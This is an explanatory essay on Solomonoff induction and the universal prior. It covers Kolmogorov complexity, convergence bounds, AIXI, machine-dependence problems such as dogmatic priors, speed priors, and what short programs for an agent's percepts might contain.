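# Simplicity priors and Solomonoff induction: what an agent can infer about the world behind its percepts

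## What does it mean to explain one's percepts by the shortest program?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and averages over what those programs would produce next, giving short programs much more weight than long ones. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced the method in 1960 and set it out in a 1964 paper, "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference". No real computer can carry it out in full, so people mostly use it as an ideal for judging other ways of reasoning.

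Much of the interest in Solomonoff induction is philosophical. An agent learns about its surroundings only through its percepts, and many different worlds could produce the same percepts. Solomonoff induction gives an exact rule for weighing these candidate worlds. It is harder to settle whether the rule identifies a world or only provides a good way to predict the next percept, and the answer depends on the details of the rule.

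### Turning the world into a sequence

A percept is one unit of what an agent observes, written as one or more bits (zeros and ones). The percept stream is the whole sequence so far. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the example of a robot with a webcam. If the camera delivers 1920 by 1080 pixels in 32-bit colour, sixty times a second, each frame is a number about 66 million bits long and the stream grows by roughly four billion bits a second, with no labels such as "sunrise" or "cat".

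Any question about the world must therefore be rephrased as a question about the stream of percepts. One character in the dialogue asks how probable it is that Canada will invade the United States. The method has no variable for Canada, so the nearest question it can answer is how probable it is, given every frame so far, that a later frame will show a news page announcing the invasion. Much of the philosophical argument over Solomonoff induction is about whether this translation loses anything.

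Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, curve fitting and concept learning can all be framed as sequence prediction. They add that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only the predictions matter and not the models behind them, since decisions depend on what happens next. Someone who wants to know what the world is like need not share this view.

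### Programs as explanations

In this setting, an explanation of a stream of percepts is a program that prints it. Comparing programs requires a fixed computer to run them on, and the usual choice is a universal Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes symbols on it, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it, so a single universal machine can run every program. Program length means length in bits on the chosen universal machine, and a different choice gives somewhat different lengths.

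The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand nines with a string of a thousand digits picked at random. The strings are equally long, but a one-line loop can print the nines, while a program that prints the random digits will typically have to contain nearly all of them. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is also short, but it fits a vast number of strings, so it doesn't specify any particular one.

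This set-up needs a small change for a percept stream, because percepts arrive one after another and might never stop. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses a monotone Turing machine, which reads its program from a one-way tape and writes its output on another, so it cannot change a bit once it has printed it. A program fits the stream x if its output begins with x, whatever it prints afterwards.

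### The universal prior

Solomonoff's central quantity adds up all the programs that fit:

M(x) = Σ 2^-length(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

A 12-bit program contributes 1/4096 to the sum, and each additional bit halves the contribution. M is the universal prior. A prior is the set of probabilities one starts with before seeing any evidence.

The sum needs a rule about which bit strings count as programs. If "0", "1" and "01" all counted, their weights alone would add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4, which is more than one. The standard rule is that no valid program may be the beginning of another. Rathmanner and Hutter instead count only minimal programs for x, which would no longer produce x if any bits were cut off the end.

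More intuitively, M(x) is the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x if a fair coin decides every bit on its program tape. For example, the chance that the tape begins with a particular 12-bit program is 2^-12.

Prediction takes one division. If x is the stream so far and a is a possible next bit, the probability of a is

M(xa) / M(x)

The denominator collects the weight of every program that fits the past, and the numerator collects the weight of those that go on to print a. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence. When a new percept contradicts a program, that program drops out of the sums, and the survivors keep the weights they had. (Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the ratios for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one. One can rescale them.)

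### Ten bits, worked through

Take an invented case in which the stream is 0101010101 and only three programs are in the running. All the lengths are made up.

| Program | Length in bits | Probability of the ten bits | Weight | Share of the total | Chance that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 12 | 1 | 2^-12 | 0.888 | 1 |
| Print these ten bits, then ones | 22 | 1 | 2^-22 | 0.001 | 0 |
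| Fair coin | 5 | 2^-10 | 2^-15 | 0.111 | 1/2 |

Each program's weight is 2^-length times the probability it gives the data. Multiplying the three weights by 2^22 gives 1024, 1 and 128, which sum to 1153. The next bit is 0 with probability 1 under "repeat 01" and 1/2 under the coin, so the overall probability of a 0 is (1024 + 64) / 1153, or about 0.944.

The coin is the shortest of the three programs. It is seven bits shorter than "repeat 01", so before any data it outweighs that program by 128 to 1. Each observed bit halves the coin's weight. After four bits, the method still gives a probability of only 0.56 that the next bit is 0. Seven bits of data offset the difference in length, and the two programs then have equal weight. After ten bits, "repeat 01" outweighs the coin by 8 to 1.

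If the eleventh bit is a 1, "Repeat 01" is ruled out permanently. The coin then has 64 units of weight against 1 for the program that copied out the data, and the probability of another 1 is 33/65, barely better than even. The copying program catches up with the coin only after seven ones in a row, counting the eleventh bit. Every finite stream has a copying program, but it seldom matters because it has to contain the data. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to a scientific hypothesis built to fit the evidence, which becomes long as a result.

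### Where chance comes in

The table mixes two kinds of thing. "Repeat 01" prints a definite string, whereas "fair coin" only assigns probabilities to strings, and the definition of M mentions nothing but programs that print. There is in fact a second form of the universal prior:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^-K(ν) · ν(x)

Each ν is now a probability distribution over streams, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and the sum runs over all the computable ones. Strictly, the class is slightly wider and includes distributions that a program can only approach from below. The coin belongs to this second sum. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. This is not obvious, and the character who defends Solomonoff induction in the Arbital dialogue says he can't quite see why it should be true.

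In the toy case, the coin can be replaced by a deterministic 5-bit program that copies the rest of the program tape to the output. To print 0101010101, the tape must hold the five bits of the program followed by the ten bits of the output, so the weight is 2^-15, the same as with the coin. For a biased coin, the program must instead decode the rest of the tape so that the more common outcome uses fewer bits. Such replacements work in general because, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain, any random source is equivalent to a weighted average of deterministic ones.

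This limits what an agent can infer from its own predictions. It can describe the source of its percepts as truly random or as a deterministic process with a long list of arbitrary bits as input, and both descriptions give the same predictions for the next percept.

### One program or all of them

Solomonoff induction averages over every program that fits the data. People often summarise it as "believe the shortest program that fits the data", which is not quite accurate but is tempting because the shortest program tends to hold a large share of the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter remark informally that M(x) is roughly 2^-K(x), because a program n bits longer than the shortest contributes only 2^-n as much. In the toy case, "repeat 01" has 89 per cent of the total weight.

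Someone who trusted only that program would predict 0 with certainty, while the average gives a 1 a probability of about 0.056. The difference looks small on a single bit, but it can become enormous over a long run, and we can see why with a simple counting argument.

Suppose the true source is a deterministic program K bits long, and the agent must guess each bit. If the agent always follows the shortest program that still fits, each mistake rules out the program it was following, and there may be nearly 2^K wrong programs to rule out. If the agent instead gives every fitting program of length L a weight of 2^-L and guesses the bit with more total weight behind it, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true program's weight of 2^-K, so the agent makes at most K mistakes. For a 12-bit program, the first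 method could make up to about 4,000 mistakes, while the second would make at most 12.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that a similar gap exists for random sources. MDL, or minimum description length, is the principle of choosing the one model that gives the shortest description of model and data together. If w is the prior weight of the true source, the error bound is ln(1/w) for the average over models and of order 1/w for the single best model, as *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* also reports. Choosing one model does eventually lead to the right predictions, but convergence is exponentially slower in the worst case, and the bound is tight even when the candidates are just coins with different biases. Poland and Hutter point out that much everyday machine learning also fits a single model, with some penalty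 for complexity, and predicts from it.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* warns that compression isn't necessarily good for prediction just because it is good for identifying a hypothesis, but then argues that strong compression almost always gives optimal prediction. This is consistent with the worst-case result, which concerns the least favourable sources.

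The right procedure depends on the agent's goal. Sunehag and Hutter distinguish predicting the coming bits from identifying the program that produced them. An agent that wants to predict should average over programs, while one that wants to identify the program is doing something closer to MDL. When only the bits matter, they write, the chosen program is "only a representation of that prediction and not really a hypothesis". Anyone who hopes to learn about the world by inspecting short programs has to take this remark into account, because the strongest theorem about Solomonoff induction is about prediction.

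### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Solomonoff proved the theorem fourteen years after his 1964 paper, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Call the true source μ, and suppose that μ is some computable probability distribution over streams. At every step, take the true probability that the next bit is 1, subtract the probability that Solomonoff induction gives, and square the difference. Average this over the streams that μ might produce, then add up the results for all steps, without end. The total is at most about

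K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

For a source of 12 bits this is 4.2, and for a source of 1,000 bits it is 347. An endless sum of positive terms can stay finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. One can also count large errors: with the 12-bit source, the prediction misses the true probability by more than 0.1 at no more than about 416 steps on average, over the whole of an infinite stream. (Poland and Hutter state the theorem for any number of symbols and add up the errors on all of them. With two symbols whose probabilities sum to one, the error on either is half of that total, hence the division by two.)

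The proof is short when the source is deterministic. The true program is one of the terms in M, so M of the true stream never falls below 2^-K, however long the stream gets. M of the stream is also the product of the predictions p at each step, because each prediction is a ratio and successive ratios cancel. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of -ln p over all steps is at most K ln 2. Since 1 - p is never larger than -ln p, the total shortfall from certainty, which is the sum of 1 - p, has the same limit. If the stream repeats 01 forever, the total shortfall is at most 8.3.

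That argument works for any comparison program that assigns probabilities to percepts, even if the program isn't true, so the Arbital dialogue can compare Solomonoff induction with a human infant. If the wiring instructions for an infant brain amount to a 75-megabyte program, or 600 million bits, then Solomonoff induction can fall at most 600 million bits behind the infant's predictions. It loses one bit each time it gives the next percept half the probability that the infant's brain would give. The webcam feed delivers several times 600 million bits in its first second.

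The main assumption is that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as very weak, since every scientific model made of precise rules satisfies it. The theorem does not require the percepts to be independent of each other or the source to be stable over time. Poland and Hutter stress that the true source must generally be among the candidates, although predictions are still good if some candidate is close enough to it.

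The theorem also limits only the total error, not how long it takes for the errors to end. Poland and Hutter note that the squared errors need not fall steadily. For example, a source might repeat 01 for a billion steps and then switch to ones. Its program is only a little longer than the program for repeating 01 forever, because the number one billion has a short description. An agent that has watched the first billion steps will be very confident that the pattern will continue, and it will be wrong. Because the agent doesn't know K(μ), it can't work out how much error is still to come.

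The theorem's most important limit for inferring what lies behind the percepts is that it concerns predictions, not the identity of the program. If two programs print the same stream forever, one 12 bits long and the other 20, the shorter one starts with 256 times the weight of the longer. Any percept that rules out one also rules out the other, so this ratio never changes. If the 20-bit program generates the stream, the agent will still predict well, but it will always favour the wrong program.

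Rathmanner and Hutter use the old philosophical example of black ravens to show how strong Solomonoff induction's guarantee about future observations is. On Patrick Maher's rival account of confirmation, someone who has seen 1,000 ravens out of a million, all of them black, should assign a probability of only 0.1 per cent to the claim that every raven is black. Under Solomonoff induction, the probability that no non-black raven will ever appear in the sequence of observations tends to 1 as the observations go on, provided none ever does. Rathmanner and Hutter distinguish this claim from the physical hypothesis, which is about proportions in the population that nobody observes directly.

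### Adding actions: AIXI

The agent described so far only observes, but Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that also acts, using a version of the universal prior to choose its actions. Hutter splits each percept into an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximise. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept.

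The candidate explanations are now environment programs. An environment program q does not print percepts out of nothing. It receives the agent's actions as a separate input and returns percepts as output. In the definition that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives, the weight of a possible history is

Σ 2^-length(q), over all q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

where the a's are actions, the o's observations and the r's rewards, up to the end of a finite lifetime of m cycles. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this sum as Solomonoff's M with actions included.

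An environment program receives the agent's actions as input and doesn't have to encode them, so it can be a much shorter explanation of the percepts. Suppose an agent sets a switch on or off a hundred times in an irregular pattern, and a lamp is on exactly when the switch is. The record of the lamp alone is a hundred patternless bits, and without the switch positions as input, no program much shorter than a hundred bits prints it. An environment program needs only the rule that the lamp follows the switch, which might take ten bits.

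AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward, averaged over all environment programs that still fit the history. Suppose two such programs remain, a 10-bit program that gives a reward of 1 for pressing a button and a 13-bit program that gives 1 for leaving it alone. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so with a single cycle left, pressing has an expected reward of 8/9 and AIXI presses. With more cycles left, AIXI calculates over its whole remaining lifetime, assuming it will take the best action at each of its turns and averaging over the environment's possible responses. If it presses and gets no reward, the 10-bit program no longer fits the history, and AIXI leaves the button alone from then on.

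The guarantees are weaker here than for pure prediction. Hutter shows that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but he concedes that several of the optimality results fall short of what one would want. Part of the difficulty is that an agent that acts needs to know what would have followed the actions it didn't take, and it never receives the percepts that would correct its guesses.

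The definition also puts the agent in the unusual position of being computed outside its environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines connected by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read or write. AIXI's inferences about its environment are therefore about the program running on the other machine.

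## Why should shorter programs count for more, and who decides what is short?

Solomonoff induction halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. Part of the reason is that there are infinitely many programs and their prior weights can add up to at most 1, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Fewer than a thousand programs can have a weight above 1/1,000, so beyond some length every program must have a weight of at most 1/1,000.

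This normalisation argument is sound, but it proves much less than the universal prior needs. It would let an agent put half of its belief in any one 1,000-bit program and spread the rest as usual. It also gives no special role to length, because the weights must fall towards zero along any list of all the programs, including one in random order. Nor does it determine how fast the weights fall. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, bases the prior on Occam's razor (prefer the simplest explanation) and a principle of Epicurus (keep every explanation that fits), and remarks that "any monotone decreasing function" of complexity could serve.

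### Keeping up with every rival

A better argument is based on what the weights achieve, and it generalises the previous section's bound on how far Solomonoff induction can fall behind an infant's brain. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Tom Sterkenburg (2026) explains that a weighted average of predictors can fall behind any one of them by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that predictor's prior weight. A predictor with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore get at most ten bits ahead, however long the stream runs.

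This property is called dominance, and it requires no assumption about where the stream comes from. If the average covers every computable predictor, the agent can't fall far behind any method a computer could carry out. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does.

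Dominance holds for any positive weights, and the weights only limit how far ahead each rival predictor can get. Under the simplicity weighting, a predictor with a 1,000-bit program can lead by up to 1,000 bits. If an agent instead gave this predictor half of the total weight, that predictor could lead by at most one bit, but every other predictor could get one bit further ahead.

### Does this vindicate Occam's razor?

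*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) calls Solomonoff induction a universal and theoretically optimal framework that embodies Occam's razor. It is natural to conclude, as many people do, that simple hypotheses deserve preference because the best possible predictor gives them more weight.

Sterkenburg objects that the proof that the agent predicts well doesn't rely on a preference for simplicity. The agent predicts well on every computable source because its prior dominates every computable predictor, which only requires giving each predictor some positive weight. He also points out that the link between weight and program length depends on how we write the prior down. Usually the program tape is filled by flipping a fair coin, but a biased coin provably gives exactly the same family of priors if we change the machines to match. If the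 coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of twelve ones has a probability of 0.28, while a program of three zeros has a probability of 0.001. The longer program then counts for more, even though the family of priors is the same.

Weighting each predictor by 2^-K, where K is its complexity, is less arbitrary than the normalisation argument suggests. Suppose a k-bit program can compute a different set of weights. Those weights define a code in which a predictor of weight w takes about log₂(1/w) bits to describe. A universal machine can use this code after reading the k-bit program, so the predictor's complexity is at most about log₂(1/w) + k. The simplicity weighting therefore gives every predictor at least about 2^-k of the weight it has under the rival scheme, and no computable scheme can give predictors more weight by more than a constant factor.

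But the constant factor can be huge, and the reply works equally well for any universal machine. Sterkenburg notes that every predictor corresponds to some code that gives short descriptions to the streams to which the predictor assigns high probability. In that sense every predictor favours simplicity, so the advice to favour simplicity gives no guidance until someone specifies the language.

The connection between simplicity and probability is also weaker outside universal machines. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies simple outputs that have a low probability. On a finite state transducer, a much more limited machine, prediction accuracy was only 63 per cent under uniform sampling. The paper concludes that Occam's razor still holds there, but that the argument for it is somewhat weaker because it is not so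 rare for the more complex of two hypotheses to be the more likely one. Applying the razor to nature requires assuming that nature resembles a universal machine with random input.

### What the constant permits

The standard answer to worries about language is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

Here c is the length of a compiler, a program that makes V imitate U, and c is the same for every x. If c is 4,000 bits, it hardly matters for a stream of a billion bits.

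The theorem sets no limit on c, though, and an invented example shows how much the choice of machine can matter. Suppose that on an ordinary machine U, a program for ordinary physics takes 1,000 bits. A strange program that follows ordinary physics until midnight and then prints only zeros takes 1,020 bits, since it has to contain both the physics and the time. U therefore favours ordinary physics by 2^20, or about a million to one. Another machine, V, has the strange program built in and runs it when the tape begins with 00000. When the tape begins with 4,000 ones, V treats everything after them as U would. Any other tape produces nothing.

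V can run every program, so it is universal and the theorem applies to it. On V, the strange hypothesis takes 5 bits to write and ordinary physics takes 5,000. The odds in favour of the strange hypothesis are therefore 2^4995 to one, a number 1,504 digits long. Both programs predict the same percepts until midnight, so nothing the agent perceives before then changes these odds. If the world carries on after midnight, the agent incurs a loss of 4,995 bits at once. This is within its guarantee, which allows its loss to exceed the physics program's by up to 5,000 bits.

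A 5-bit hypothesis that treats every bit as a coin toss starts out ahead of the physics program because it is shorter. If the physics program predicts each bit correctly, it overtakes the coin-toss hypothesis after 4,995 bits, which the webcam from the previous section delivers in about a microsecond. So the choice of machine soon stops mattering between hypotheses that the data already separate. It still matters a great deal between hypotheses that have agreed so far, and if two programs will print the same percepts forever, it permanently decides which one the agent prefers. This last case matters most for someone asking what lies behind the percepts.

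Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines like V "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if already observed and otherwise blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about the next one. Whether green is simpler than grue depends on which word is basic in the language.

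Sterkenburg explains why the invariance theorem is less reassuring than it looks. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as the stream grows, but for a fixed stream, we can choose two machines that make the difference between its complexities, and the ratio between its probabilities, as large as we like. He adds that even for two fixed machines, there are streams on which their predictions never converge.

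### A bad machine is worse for an agent that acts

A predictor with a bad machine sees its mistakes, but AIXI, the idealised agent that chooses actions, may never see them. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture for as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first departure, the environment gives a reward of zero forever, which they call hell. The dogmatic prior is a universal prior that assigns about 99 per cent of the weight to this environment and the rest to the ordinary mixture.

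Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent expects an average reward of 0.3 from doing nothing. Any other action leads with probability of about 0.99 to hell, where the reward is always 0, so the expected value of that action is at most about 0.01. The agent therefore does nothing. Experience can't correct this, because the environment containing hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts for as long as the agent does nothing. The agent will try another action only if the reward it expects from doing nothing falls almost to zero.

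The same trick can make AIXI fail at prediction. If each correctly predicted bit earns a reward of 1, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. AIXI does succeed at this task if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then can't affect its choices. Under another construction, the indifference prior, the agent's actions during its finite lifetime don't affect its expected reward, so every policy is optimal.

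Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. Adding deliberate exploration reduces the prior's influence, but the agent then has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

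An obvious response is to allow only natural machines. Under one proposal, a machine is natural if it and a reference machine can each imitate the other with a short compiler. This doesn't exclude much. The dogmatic machine in the example above can imitate the ordinary one with only seven extra bits, and the compiler in the other direction needs little beyond a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing. The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use. Leike and Hutter describe a more ambitious attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined jumping at random from machine to machine, with shorter compilers making a jump more likely. He looked for the machines on which one would spend the most time, but the calculation has no stable answer.

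### No computer can run it

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can compute the universal prior. One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in turns and adding each program's weight once it has printed x. The total converges to M(x), but nobody can tell in general how close it is, because no method can always decide whether a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps will print x later.

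Predictions are harder still, because each one is a ratio of two such totals. Finding a program that prints x and then a 0 raises only the denominator for "next bit 1", so the estimate can fall as well as rise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) classifies these predictions as limit computable, meaning that the estimates converge to the right value but may not get closer at each step.

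In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, attacking Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction, gave an argument that explains why cleverer programming won't help. For any computable predictor, we can construct a stream of bits in which each bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if there is a tie. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never does better than guessing. Yet the stream is computable, and its program is little more than the predictor's own code with an instruction to choose the less likely bit. If the predictor always gives both bits a probability of 1/2, the stream can be all zeros.

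It follows that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff induction does learn them all, so it can't be computable. Sterkenburg describes the mathematics behind the universal prior as an attempt to escape Putnam's argument by admitting distributions that a program can only approach from below. The prior belongs to this wider class, but its predictions can't be approached from below, and a version of Putnam's argument applies to them. Anyone using the method would have to stop approximating at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and there is a simple stream it will never learn.

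### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot combine their replies to two of these problems. The first problem is that the prior depends on the machine. Defenders reply that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. This is a theorem, but it holds only almost surely, so there can be exceptional data streams. The second problem is that the prior is uncomputable. Defenders reply that it can be approximated computably, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

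The convergence theorem requires that the two priors give probability zero to the same events. Universal priors meet this requirement because each gives any stream at least a constant fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Two computable approximations, p and q, may fail it. By Putnam's argument, p gives probability zero to its own troublesome stream, but q may give that stream positive probability, and vice versa. The theorem then doesn't apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that in such a case at least one of the priors must give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

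Accepting only approximations that agree about what is impossible would mean choosing in advance which computable streams to rule out, because each approximation rules out at least one. Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid that kind of assumption.

Neth also considers the objection that the agent's real beliefs might follow the uncomputable prior, with the approximations serving only as calculating tools. He doubts that a physical agent could have such beliefs, since it seems that whatever it represents and acts on must be computable. His argument shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but not how often useful approximations would diverge. This is not a problem for people who treat a prior as a personal starting point, but it does count against the claim that an agent we could build would have a universal and objective prior.

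Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that "approximating Solomonoff induction" means much. Rathmanner and Hutter count even ordinary file compressors such as Lempel-Ziv as approximations of Kolmogorov complexity, to varying degrees. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method is an approximation under some choice of universal machine and finite limits. He thinks it is more informative to ask what a particular method assumes and when those assumptions suit the data.

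### Charging for time

Other researchers have changed the prior so that a computer can handle it. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, complains that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative builds on Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

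The speed prior penalises programs for running time as well as for length. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. *The New AI* states the principle behind Schmidhuber's version: all the data that no method can compute within time t should together have a probability at most proportional to 1/t.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant with a simpler formula:

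S(x) = Σ 2^-length(p) / time(p, x), over all programs p that print x

The universal prior gives a 12-bit program 1,024 times the weight of a 22-bit one, however long each takes to run. If the 12-bit program needs a million steps and the 22-bit program a thousand, dividing each weight by running time makes the two almost equal, at 1.02 to 1. Schmidhuber's original speed prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the same formula with each length doubled, which gives the shorter program about 1,050 times the weight of the longer one. A penalty on running time also affects how much weight goes to worlds that run inside a simulation.

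Both versions are computable, but they are slow to compute and have weaker error guarantees than Solomonoff induction. If a program can generate the stream in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the stream's length), both make a number of errors that grows at most with the logarithm of that length, while Solomonoff induction makes only a finite number in total. For random sources, Filan and colleagues prove a bound for their own variant but leave the question open for Schmidhuber's. Slower sources have no such guarantee. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant, and Filan and colleagues use a version of Putnam's argument to show that neither can run in polynomial time.

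A speed prior also makes a substantive assumption about the world. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) calls the speed prior the most conservative of the three priors it compares. If data came from the speed prior, further computing would almost certainly not reveal a much shorter description than the best one found so far.

A stricter approach, time-limited induction, sets a time limit and ignores every program that exceeds it. Filan and colleagues discuss a method of this kind by Vladimir Vovk, which runs in polynomial time. The method can fail on sources that need only slightly more time, and its user has to choose the limits in advance, whereas a speed prior requires no such choice. Time-limited induction and speed priors both still depend on the choice of language, because they measure program length on a chosen machine.

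### What if the universe isn't computable?

The convergence theorem in the previous section assumes that a computable source produces the percepts. Sterkenburg finds it hard to judge whether nature satisfies this assumption, and he quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature, as far as Schervish knows, doesn't share statisticians' computational limits. Solomonoff induction may seem to rule out uncomputable universes without evidence.

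The best reply relies on dominance. The bound on how far the agent can fall behind a rival holds whatever the source of the stream. It requires only that the rival's way of reasoning be computable, which is plausible for any method people could write down and follow.

A beacon in space might emit a sequence of bits that no program can generate. Solomonoff induction can't learn to predict the whole sequence, but neither can anyone who works by explicit rules, so no such rival can predict it much better. If the bits reveal which computer programs will eventually stop, an astronomer could use them to forecast the behaviour of machines on Earth. The astronomer reads the bits as they arrive and calculates from them. This procedure is computable even though the sequence is not, so it is already among the agent's candidates, and the agent can fall behind the astronomer by only about the procedure's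 length in bits.

The reply assumes that human reasoning is computable, and it guarantees success only relative to other methods. If every computable method predicts badly, Solomonoff induction may too. The reply also faces Sterkenburg's earlier difficulty, since nobody can use the method that keeps up with all computable methods.

This reply also changes what the programs are. In the convergence theorem they can be thought of as candidate worlds, one of which produces the percepts, but here they are ways of forecasting. The program that matches the astronomer reads the beacon's bits and uses them well, but it doesn't explain how the beacon produces them.

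## What does a short program for an agent's percepts contain?

A program that fits a percept stream may be only a forecasting rule, or it may compute a whole world and print what one observer in it would see. People who write about Solomonoff induction usually expect the shortest programs for a rich stream, such as video from a robot's camera, to compute a world. Nobody can check this directly, because no method can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so they argue for it by comparing program lengths.

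### Four parts

A program that prints a camera's feed by computing a world needs four kinds of information: laws, starting conditions, a pointer and a bridge rule. The laws determine how the state of the world changes from one moment to the next, and the starting conditions give its first state. Together they fix the world's entire history, which may contain billions of cameras, but nothing in that history identifies one as the agent's. The pointer therefore specifies where and when to look. The bridge rule turns what is there into bits, for example by reading the charge on each cell of the light sensor, row by row, and writing a 32-bit number for each pixel.

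length = laws + starting conditions + pointer + bridge rule

The program must include the last two parts, because one that prints the state of the universe instead of the percepts gets no weight, however accurate its physics.

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found it fairly plausible that short programs compute a world and then extract percepts from it. He was less sure that the two tasks would occupy separate stretches of code, since a shorter program might use the same bits twice, for example by treating the code for the world as an address within that world. If the code for the world's laws and starting state is 1,000 bits long and the instruction to reuse it is 20, specifying the place it happens to point to takes only 20 more bits, while specifying a neighbouring place might take 300. The sum of the four parts is therefore an upper limit on the length of the shortest program.

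### Why not list the patterns in the feed?

An agent could also describe the feed without modelling a world. Most pixels keep their colour from one frame to the next, the picture slides left when the robot turns right, and scenes darken at dusk. Each of these rules shortens the description, but the rule itself takes bits to write down, and its exceptions take more. A cup that passes behind a chair and comes out on the other side breaks the rule about colours twice. The agent could add a rule for cups, but that rule wouldn't cover cats. A program that computes solid objects and light produces the cup, the cat and their shadows from the same laws, which need to be written only once.

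Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feed is a million bits long. One program uses 1,000 bits for the laws and the starting state and 300 for the pointer and bridge rule, and it prints the feed exactly. It is 1,300 bits long, while a program that copies out the feed needs slightly more than a million. A third program uses fifty rules of 100 bits each and predicts 98 per cent of the feed. It needs about 141,000 more bits to specify which 20,000 bits the rules get wrong, for a total of about 146,000. Even if the rules made only 100 mistakes, specifying where they were would take about 1,470 bits, which is more than the whole program that computes the world.

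If the feed doubles in length, the list of exceptions roughly doubles too, while the world program stays at 1,300 bits. If heat in a real camera's sensor makes 10,000 of the million bits as unpredictable as coin tosses, the world program has to include those bits and grows to about 11,300. But any other program has to include them too, so the noise doesn't give another program an advantage.

### The observer's location as part of a theory

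Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, applies this accounting to physics. Over the centuries, people have replaced a small world centred on themselves with a solar system, a galaxy, a vast universe and, in some theories, many universes. Each step made the observer's place less special. Hutter argues that this progression eventually destroys a theory's predictive power, because observers can't use a theory that contains everything to predict which part of it they will see.

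His extreme case is a world made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. Every finite string appears somewhere in this sequence, including a complete digital record of our universe. A program of perhaps 50 bits can generate the sequence, and that program is a far shorter theory than any physics.

To print the camera's feed, however, the program must also specify where in the sequence to start reading. The feed is one of the numbers in the sequence (if it begins with a 0, we can put a 1 in front and skip it), and its position in the list is that same number, so specifying the position takes as many bits as the feed. A much shorter address is unlikely, because of all million-bit strings, fewer than one in a thousand can have an address more than ten bits shorter than the string.

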